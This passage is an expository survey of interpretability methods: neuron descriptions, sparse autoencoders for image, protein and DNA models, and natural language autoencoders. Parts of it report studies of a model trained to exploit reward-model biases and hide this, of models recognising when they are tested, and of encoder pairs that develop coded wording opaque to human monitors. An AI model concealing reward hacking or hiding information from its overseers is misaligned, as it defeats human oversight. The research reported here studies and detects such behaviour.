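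Likewise, the first number of the rotated disc code would be a clean feature if people had a word for size and brightness together. So whether someone reports a neuron as polysemantic depends partly on the concepts that person has. But if people can always invent a word or choose a vague one, they can call any neuron clean, and then nothing could count as evidence of mixing.

Someone who tries enough loose descriptions can easily find one that fits a neuron's strongest pictures by chance. Suppose a neuron is arbitrary, so the ten pictures that activate it most strongly are a random draw. A loose description, such as "contains something pointed", might fit half of all pictures. The chance that it fits all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But someone who tries 1,000 independent descriptions this loose has a 62% chance of finding at least one that fits. A narrow description that fits 1%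 of pictures would fit all ten with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

The best protection against a lucky fit is to settle on the description first and then test it on new examples. A loose description that fitted ten pictures by luck has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting the next ten. The new examples should also include near misses, which for the V-shape neuron would be a round-faced cat, a car from the side, and Vs on roofs, collars and folded paper. If "V shape" is the right description, the neuron should stay inactive for the cat and the car and activate for the Vs.

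Tigges and colleagues ran several tests of this kind. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. But even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages, much as people in the two-image test could choose correctly by elimination. Predicting strong activations word by word was harder. Replacing a neuron's real activations with predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

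In their most demanding test, they used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description invented to fit a random list of passages would be very unlikely to do that, so success shows that the description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, though it could still miss another kind of text that does so. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual text, including gibberish, jailbreak attempts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Unexpected behaviour is most likely on such text, and a description that only summarises familiar passages is most likely to fail there.

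According to an older passage quoted in *How to understand “individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space”?*, random directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than neurons. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes. The same control would make the 90% figure easier to judge. The describer would receive neurons and random directions without knowing which were which, and would have to find one main job for each. If the describer found one for 60% of the random directions, most of the 90% would reflect the describer's ingenuity.

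## Sparse dictionaries of features in models of images, proteins and DNA

Researchers who doubt that people can interpret single neurons look for other directions in the activations that they can interpret. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. The method needs no labels and works on any list of numbers, so researchers can apply it to models of images and proteins almost unchanged, though they need other ways to check what the entries mean.

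### Rebuilding activations from a few parts

Let a be the list of n activations from one layer. The dictionary has m entries, usually many times n, and entry j has a direction dⱼ of length 1. An encoder estimates how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder adds the entries up:

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · a + bⱼ)

â = c + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here wⱼ · a is a weighted sum of the activations, and bⱼ and c are constants. The numbers zⱼ are the code for a, and â is the rebuilt version. Training starts from random weights and adjusts w, b, d and c over many activations to minimise

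L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, such a large dictionary could rebuild the activations perfectly with entries that mean nothing.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares several other ways to enforce sparsity. A *top-k* autoencoder keeps the k largest zⱼ and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry and penalises the number of active entries instead of their sum. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, so that smaller parts of the dictionary must also rebuild the activations on their own.

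We can try this on the network that stored "cat", "car" and "boat" as directions 120 degrees apart in two neurons. Suppose training has found those three directions, the encoder uses them too (wⱼ = dⱼ), and all the constants are zero.

| Present in the picture | Activations a | Weighted sums (cat, car, boat) | Code z | Rebuilt â | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
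| Cat, and a faint car of strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.12 |

The encoder reconstructs the picture of the car alone perfectly. In the second picture, the correct code is (1, 0.4, 0), but the encoder misses the car because the cat's direction partly cancels it. A slower encoder, *matching pursuit*, picks the strongest entry, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Here the remainder is (0, 0.35), in which it finds a car of strength 0.3.

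The penalty also shrinks the codes. With λ = 0.2, the best code for the car alone is 0.9 instead of 1, since that lowers the total loss from 0.20 to 0.19. Top-k avoids this shrinkage. More seriously, the penalty can make the dictionary merge concepts that always occur together. Suppose "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions, and in the training pictures every square is red and every red thing is square. Two separate entries add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single "red square" entry pointing halfway between them adds √2, or about 1.41, and rebuilds the activations equally well. So sparsity favours compact descriptions, which may or may not use a person's concepts.

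Someone still has to label the entries, usually by describing what activates them most and testing the description on new inputs, as Gemini did for CosyVoice3. When experts have already labelled the data, researchers can skip the description and measure how well an entry's activity matches each label. The standard measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of the entry's activations that fall on labelled examples, and recall R is the share of labelled examples on which the entry is active.

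### Pictures with one thing changed

In Colin and colleagues' 2024 experiments, people could predict dictionary entries in two older image networks better than they could predict neurons. Klotz and colleagues used existing labels instead of human participants. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the entries with labels for 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

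A concept can be spread over several entries, so each label was matched with a small group of entries, usually up to three, and the concept was counted as present if any entry in the group was active. This can capture a concept that has split into kinds, such as "horse" into grazing horses and ridden horses, but not one that needs two entries active at once, such as "striped belly" from "stripes" and "belly".

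Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size from each trained dictionary's score. On images of everyday scenes, Matryoshka dictionaries of 256 and 2,048 entries scored 0.34 and 0.40 above that baseline when groups could have up to ten entries. The trained dictionaries therefore contained information about the labels, but they all scored well below linear probes trained on those labels.

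Klotz and colleagues then tested whether the matched entries follow the concept itself or something that accompanies it. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird gained one attribute in place of another, such as a spotted breast instead of a plain one. In 2,534 pairs, one kind of object disappeared from a scene. The score is

(average change in the added concept's entries) − (average change in the removed concept's entries)

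where each change is +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. The score was close to zero for untrained dictionaries and clearly positive for trained ones. An existing measure of whether entries have a single meaning, by contrast, hardly changed when an untrained dictionary replaced a trained one.

The two tests favored different dictionary sizes. For top-k dictionaries trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The results for everyday scenes diverged similarly for most designs. Medium-sized dictionaries were the best compromise. Some of the edits were faulty, and reviewers rejected about 11% of bird pairs in a blind recheck of those that had passed the automatic filter. But faulty edits would lower the scores at every size, so they don't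 explain the fall.

Some entries were a poor fit for their matched labels. The four pictures that most activated the entry matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Entries matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds that were orange underneath. "Purple underparts" is a rare attribute, and none of the top four pictures for it had it.

### Descriptions that have to predict activity

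Sparse autoencoders assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, that each concept has its own direction and an activation is a sum of a few such directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether dictionaries that fit this hypothesis are also understandable. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three image models and three collections of photographs, for a total of 27 combinations.

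To score an entry, they cut each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model, Gemma, received the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated the entry, and described the concept they shared. It then used that description to predict the entry's activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, in five other strongly activating pictures and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

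The dictionaries rebuilt 89 to 99% of the variance in the image models' representations, but their average description scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Neither the description score nor a separate measure of whether entries had a single meaning correlated strongly with a dictionary's reconstruction accuracy, its sparsity or how close to perpendicular its entries were. The sparser dictionaries also had more similar entries, although under the hypothesis sparse codes would be expected to occur with nearly perpendicular entries.

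This is good evidence that the usual measures are not interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the dictionaries were not very sparse. Dictionaries trained with a penalty had about half their entries active at once, and top-k dictionaries had about a fifth. Only the matching-pursuit dictionaries, with 0.8% active, resembled what the hypothesis describes, and their description scores were between 0.28 and 0.43.

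The captions may also have left out information that the entries respond to. When Chiaburu and colleagues had people do the same task, the human and automatic scores for 14 pictures correlated at 0.62. But the study covered only two entries, "branches" and "water", and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. People scored lower than Gemma on both entries, so a low score could mean that an entry is unclear or that the task is hard.

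### Binding sites in place of words

Few people can describe patterns in proteins, so *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used biologists' annotations instead. Simon and Zou trained dictionaries on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, expanding 320 neurons per layer to 10,240 entries. They compared each entry with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked features such as binding sites, disulfide bonds and structural domains on individual proteins.

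The ordinary F1 score underrated entries that precisely marked a small part of a domain. One entry was active at two fixed positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain of the test set, and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the entry's recall was 0.011 and its F1 would be about 0.02, despite perfect precision. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the entry was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This rule gives full credit for marking only a fragment of a domain, but every wrongly marked amino acid still lowers precision.

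| | Neurons | Dictionary entries | Dictionary entries, shuffled ESM-2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Matches with F1 above 0.5, best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The contrast between 46 and 2,548 exaggerates the dictionary's advantage, because the dictionary had 32 times as many candidates. As shares of the candidates, the figures are 14% and 25%. The dictionary's wider range of concepts is more impressive, though the extra candidates help there too. But size alone can't produce the matches, because a dictionary of the same size trained on ESM-2 with shuffled weights had none.

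Some entries also affected predictions in the expected way. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three entries were active on this pattern. Raising their activity at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later, where the researchers had hidden the amino acid. Entries for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers had raised them. The demonstration is convincing but simple, since most biological functions are much harder to check for than glycine.

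Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, extended the method to Boltz-2, which predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules that bind to it. Besides a list of numbers for each piece of the complex, Boltz-2 keeps one for every pair of pieces. A complex of 300 pieces has 90,000 such lists, far too many to interpret separately. PairSAE compresses the pair lists into a summary for each piece, encodes it together with the piece's own list, and uses the resulting code zᵢ to rebuild both. The rebuilt list for pieces i and j is

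p̂ᵢⱼ = R zᵢ + C zⱼ + c

where R and C are learned tables of weights. The features therefore belong to single pieces, which keeps their number manageable. But a sum of separate contributions can't fully express who is paired with whom. If i is bonded to j and k to l, the formula can't make those two pairs stand out without raising i with l or k with j as well.

Migliorini and colleagues measured the share of annotated concepts that had a matching feature with an F1 of at least 0.5. With recall measured per amino acid, the share was 29% for PairSAE at layer 33 of Boltz-2 and 0.8% for the neurons of a larger ESM-2. With recall measured per complex, the shares were 53% and 20%. Boltz-2's own neurons would have been a better baseline, because this comparison changes both the model and the method and so doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the dictionary.

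Researchers have also applied the approach to models of DNA. Migliorini and colleagues cite work by Brixi and colleagues (2025) that obtained interpretable features from Evo 2, a model of genomes. Genome annotations, which mark where genes and their parts begin and end, can be used for DNA as Swiss-Prot is for proteins.

### Features that match no annotation

In InterPLM, fewer than 20% of the dictionary entries matched Swiss-Prot concepts. An unmatched entry could be noise, a mixture, or a real pattern that nobody has annotated. Annotation is slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one of the main databases of short functional patterns contained only about 350 in 2025.

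Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 entries, giving it proteins that activated each entry to different degrees and the database's notes on those proteins. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each entry, and the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. Description quality depended very little on whether the entry matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One well-described entry responds to a spiral structure, the hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Because the predictions also used the database's notes on each protein, a good score doesn't show that someone could recognise the pattern from the sequence alone.

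Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One entry, which responds to a particular amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box, was strongly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. Another entry suggests binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes, but confirming them would need laboratory work. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, reports features that point to amino acids not previously known to stabilise the molecule. It adds that interpreting features still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts.

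The features that matter most for a prediction may be ones without labels. Migliorini and colleagues used 291 of PairSAE's 16,384 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly molecules bind, and explained 53% of the variance. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the binding molecule rather than the protein. The researchers couldn't name these features because few annotations exist for such molecules. For one of them, they could show where on the molecule it was active and that complexes with it had higher predicted binding. A chemist might recognise the pattern from that, but until then the feature is useful for prediction without matching a concept people already have.

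### Networks that never learned anything

InterPLM's shuffled network was an important control, because dictionaries of untrained networks can look interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained dictionaries on the random and original networks and had Llama 3.1 describe 100 entries from each. Llama then judged whether the words marked in new passages fit each entry's description.

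In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared scored close to chance. So the labelling test could detect when there was no structure at all, but it couldn't show whether a network had learned anything.

The explanations for the random networks were probably correct. A random network transforms a given word consistently, so a dictionary can contain entries that respond to that word. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to be active on one or a few word fragments, much like the shallow text features that were easy to label in CosyVoice3. In trained networks, entries in deeper layers were less tied to particular fragments, a difference the usual score doesn't take into account.

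The result doesn't hold everywhere. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which dictionaries of trained chess models captured much more of the game than those of random ones. The dictionary of the shuffled ESM-2 had hundreds of entries for single amino acids, the protein equivalent of single words, but none for the more complex concepts in Swiss-Prot. A check can therefore separate learned features from inherited ones if it tests for something that can't be read directly off the input.

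### Another seed, another dictionary

If a dictionary lists the features that a network uses, training the dictionary again should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the entries of the two autoencoders one to one so that the directions agreed as closely as possible. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave that pairing and the directions were within about 45 degrees of each other.

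The runs shared only 42% of their entries. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The overlap between runs was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty on total strength than for top-k ones. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of a model's features.

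Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a defence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sums of at most K out of M basic features, and that the inputs combine these features in enough different ways. They prove that no other dictionary can then rebuild the representations exactly with fewer than K entries per input, and that a dictionary with fewer than M entries in total would need at least 2K of them for some inputs.

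Their illustration also addresses the problem of the merged "red square" by showing that merging stops being efficient once the parts also occur separately. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The theory predicts that small dictionaries learn the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into embeddings. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their entries. For directions found by principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.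 As the theory also predicts, some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned in a still larger one.

These figures are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who compared all the entries of large dictionaries and found that the most rarely active ones were the least likely to recur. Common features are probably much more reproducible than rare ones. Still, about 30% of the entries in the small dictionaries failed to reappear in at least one larger one, and the theory can't be used to tell from a single dictionary which entries will recur.

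Two entries can also point the same way and do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one entry's contribution from a layer, recorded the change Δ in the model's output, and did the same with the matching entry from another seed to get Δ′. A pair passed if

‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖² ≤ 0.25

so the difference between the two effects could be at most half the size of the first effect. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. Almost none did in the controls, such as dictionaries with random directions or pairs that Li had shuffled. The 70% came from the smallest and sparsest dictionaries, with 3,072 entries and about 76 active at a time. The 12% came from dictionaries with 552 active at a time. In that setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose directions agreed well still failed. Someone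 who edits an image model by removing a feature can't assume that the same edit exists in another run's dictionary.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

A deeper reason why dictionaries differ may be that some concepts, such as hue, temperature or the time of year, vary gradually. If a network places the hues on a circle, no single direction represents hue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how dictionaries handle such curves and surfaces, called *manifolds*.

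Suppose all hues lie on a circle of radius 1, with red, green and blue 120 degrees apart, and only one entry may be active at a time. With n evenly spaced entries, the worst squared error is for a hue halfway between two neighbours:

error = sin²(180° / n)

The error falls from 0.75 with three entries to 0.25 with six and 0.07 with twelve. Adding entries always reduces it, which favors dictionaries that cut the circle into ever narrower pieces, such as "orange" and "slightly yellowish orange". Each piece may be easy to name, but the list doesn't show that the pieces form a circle.

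If two entries may be active at once, red, green and blue are enough to rebuild every hue exactly, because each hue lies between two of them. Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution *tiling* and this one *capture*, in which a small fixed group of entries spans the whole curve. In tests on artificial data with known curves, capture worked best when about four entries were active at a time. The curves broke into unrelated pieces when fewer were active, and when more were active, many redundant entries helped represent each point, which the researchers call *dilution*.

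They then looked at Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, where days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures formed curves or surfaces. Moving an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes affect its output. None of the five kinds of autoencoder they trained captured the shapes compactly. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. A person who read only one of these entries would see just part of how the model represents time.

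Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement between seeds. In the example with one active entry, red, green and blue do exactly as well as cyan, magenta and yellow, so one run could learn the first set and another run the second. Each entry would then be 60 degrees from the closest entry in the other run, and Paulo and Belrose's test would count all of them as different. But with six evenly spaced entries per run, no entry could be more than 30 degrees from one in the other run, and every entry could count as shared. So the explanation works better for coarse tilings or for surfaces with more dimensions than a circle.

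If two dictionaries merely divide up the same structure differently, a weighted sum of entries from one should often reproduce an entry from the other. Li tested this by fitting weighted sums of all the entries in the second dictionary. The sums helped slightly overall, but they rarely passed where the directions of the original pair had matched poorly. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 such pairs, and at most 11 passed. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, at least in image models. However, even if the dictionaries do share the same structure, a weighted sum might fail to imitate an entry that is active on only a narrow stretch of a curve.

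Overlap between entries doesn't have to be a defect either, since it matters only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure the interference between entries i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢ zⱼ]

For "cat" and "car" in the two-neuron network, dᵢ · dⱼ is −0.5. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, at strength 1, the interference is −0.5 × 0.0001 = −0.00005. If each appears in half the pictures, the interference is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, which is 2,500 times as large with the same directions. Neighbouring hues also overlap, because they are related. A measure of how perpendicular the entries are, such as the one Chiaburu and colleagues used, therefore can't distinguish harmful overlap from overlap that reflects how concepts are related.

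If the geometric view is right, people should interpret groups of entries instead of single ones. Bhalla and colleagues found such groups without labels by measuring which entries tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Comparing the entries' directions worked much worse, since entries that cover neighbouring parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. The method recovered the groups for colour and temperature, and also found one nobody had looked for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround, because entries that belong to several curves blur the groups.

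## Putting a representation into words

A dictionary entry is a direction that someone still has to label. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, uses English text as the code instead of a dictionary. One language model turns an activation into a short passage, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. If the second model succeeds, the text must carry information about the activation, but it is harder to show that a person who reads the text gets the same information from it.

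### From activation to text and back

The method starts from three copies of one language model.

- The *target* is the model that people want to understand. Its weights stay frozen. Researchers record its activation h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through in most of Anthropic's tests.
- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent the placeholder, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets about it.
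- The *reconstructor* is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from. It receives only the snippets and outputs an estimate ĥ.

The activations are scaled to length 1, and the reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

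An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that were cut off at a random point and list what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

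The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts to reduce the error. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error on each description determines the reward for that description. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

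This score doesn't reward readable text. In early trials without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style keep the text readable.

### What the descriptions brought out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

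Descriptions can also suggest where to look for the cause of a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

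The gains from reinforcement learning were sometimes small on questions whose answers the researchers knew. On one set of classification questions, accuracy with the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86% during training, so the early descriptions already contained most of the information needed to answer the questions.

The descriptions also mentioned tests when the model did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower such rates. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that an activation reflecting artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The results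 therefore show that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, but not whether "this is a test" correctly describes it.

For an audit with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. Its training data included a fictional paper on the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the one motive behind the odd behaviour without access to the training data. They succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

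That is a large relative gain, but the agents still failed the test at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional paper. Some of the revealing text may therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This matters for anyone who takes the text as a reading of that activation, though it hardly matters for an auditor. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

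In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that a description can be more useful to a reader than the original text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text already contained the information, and the descriptions made more of it usable to a weaker reader.

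The method can also describe changes in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those of a version trained to conceal a word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tried.

### Invented details and the cost of reading

The description of the couplet also quoted a line, about wearing a white jacket, that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. They advise looking for themes, especially ones that recur at neighbouring words, instead of relying on single claims.

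*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model answered questions from the description alone, and another checked each claim against the source text.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked out of ten | Assertions unsupported or contradicted |
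|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful because a wrong detail often points to the right subject. The reconstructor can learn which dynasty a passage is about from the name of a king whom the passage never mentions. The last column may also be somewhat harsh, since a correct statement about what the model expects next could count as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but it rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models.

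The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says "horizontal". Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the word "horizontal". Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now settles the matter and earns a reward. On three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness, with less growth in invented claims.

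Bazzani and Mossing instead used a judge model to reward true claims directly. Descriptions became substantially more accurate when this reward was used only for the last 50 training steps, but using it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. They also found that long training can make an NLA worse for auditing. Descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

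NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation from one layer over a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the compute by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. When Qwen3-8B had made up a result, wider averages made this easier to detect until they extended past the made-up passage. But a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of a reply became steadily harder to recover as the averages got wider.

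### One text, two readers

Training fits the text to the reconstructor, even though the text is meant for a person. If a verbalizer writes "big" for every small disc and "small" for every big one, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse the words, reconstruction is perfect but a person reading the text is wrong about every disc. A verbalizer could also get a perfect score by giving each activation a serial number, which a person would learn nothing from. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

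Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. These checks would probably miss the reversed disc code, though, because "large" and "grand" can stand for small discs just as "big" can.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a check that can catch such a code: replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. In small artificial worlds where every fact was known, all five verbalizer-reconstructor pairs with standard training developed false wording that their reconstruction depended on. After the replacement, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Real NLAs start from much richer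 language, so they may be less prone to this, but the check would be worth running on them.

For the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction score provides almost no check on most specific claims. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened reconstruction. In a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but a rough correction for these misses raises the 2% only to about 7%.

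Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested separately whether a reader could match a description to its activation and whether it could tell true claims about the activation from false ones. The reader was an NLA's own reconstructor, which could compare each candidate text with the real activation. It picked the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it picked the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

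Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. But this NLA was also built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found little support for most of what such an NLA asserts. Some of the "true" claims were therefore probably false, and even a perfect reconstructor would have had no reason to prefer them. This makes the reconstructor look worse than it is, but it doesn't give people more reason to rely on any single sentence of a description.

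The edit from rabbit to mouse is better evidence than any reconstruction score that the words in the descriptions have their ordinary meanings. If the pair had been using "mouse" to mean something else, an edit in plain English should not have produced a rhyme with "mouse". But each edit tests only a few words, and this one worked about half the time. Models, rather than people, did nearly all the reading in these experiments. Two of Anthropic's researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, but only to check an automatic grader that detected mentions of testing. A direct test of human understanding would ask people to predict what the target does next, with and without the description.

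### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

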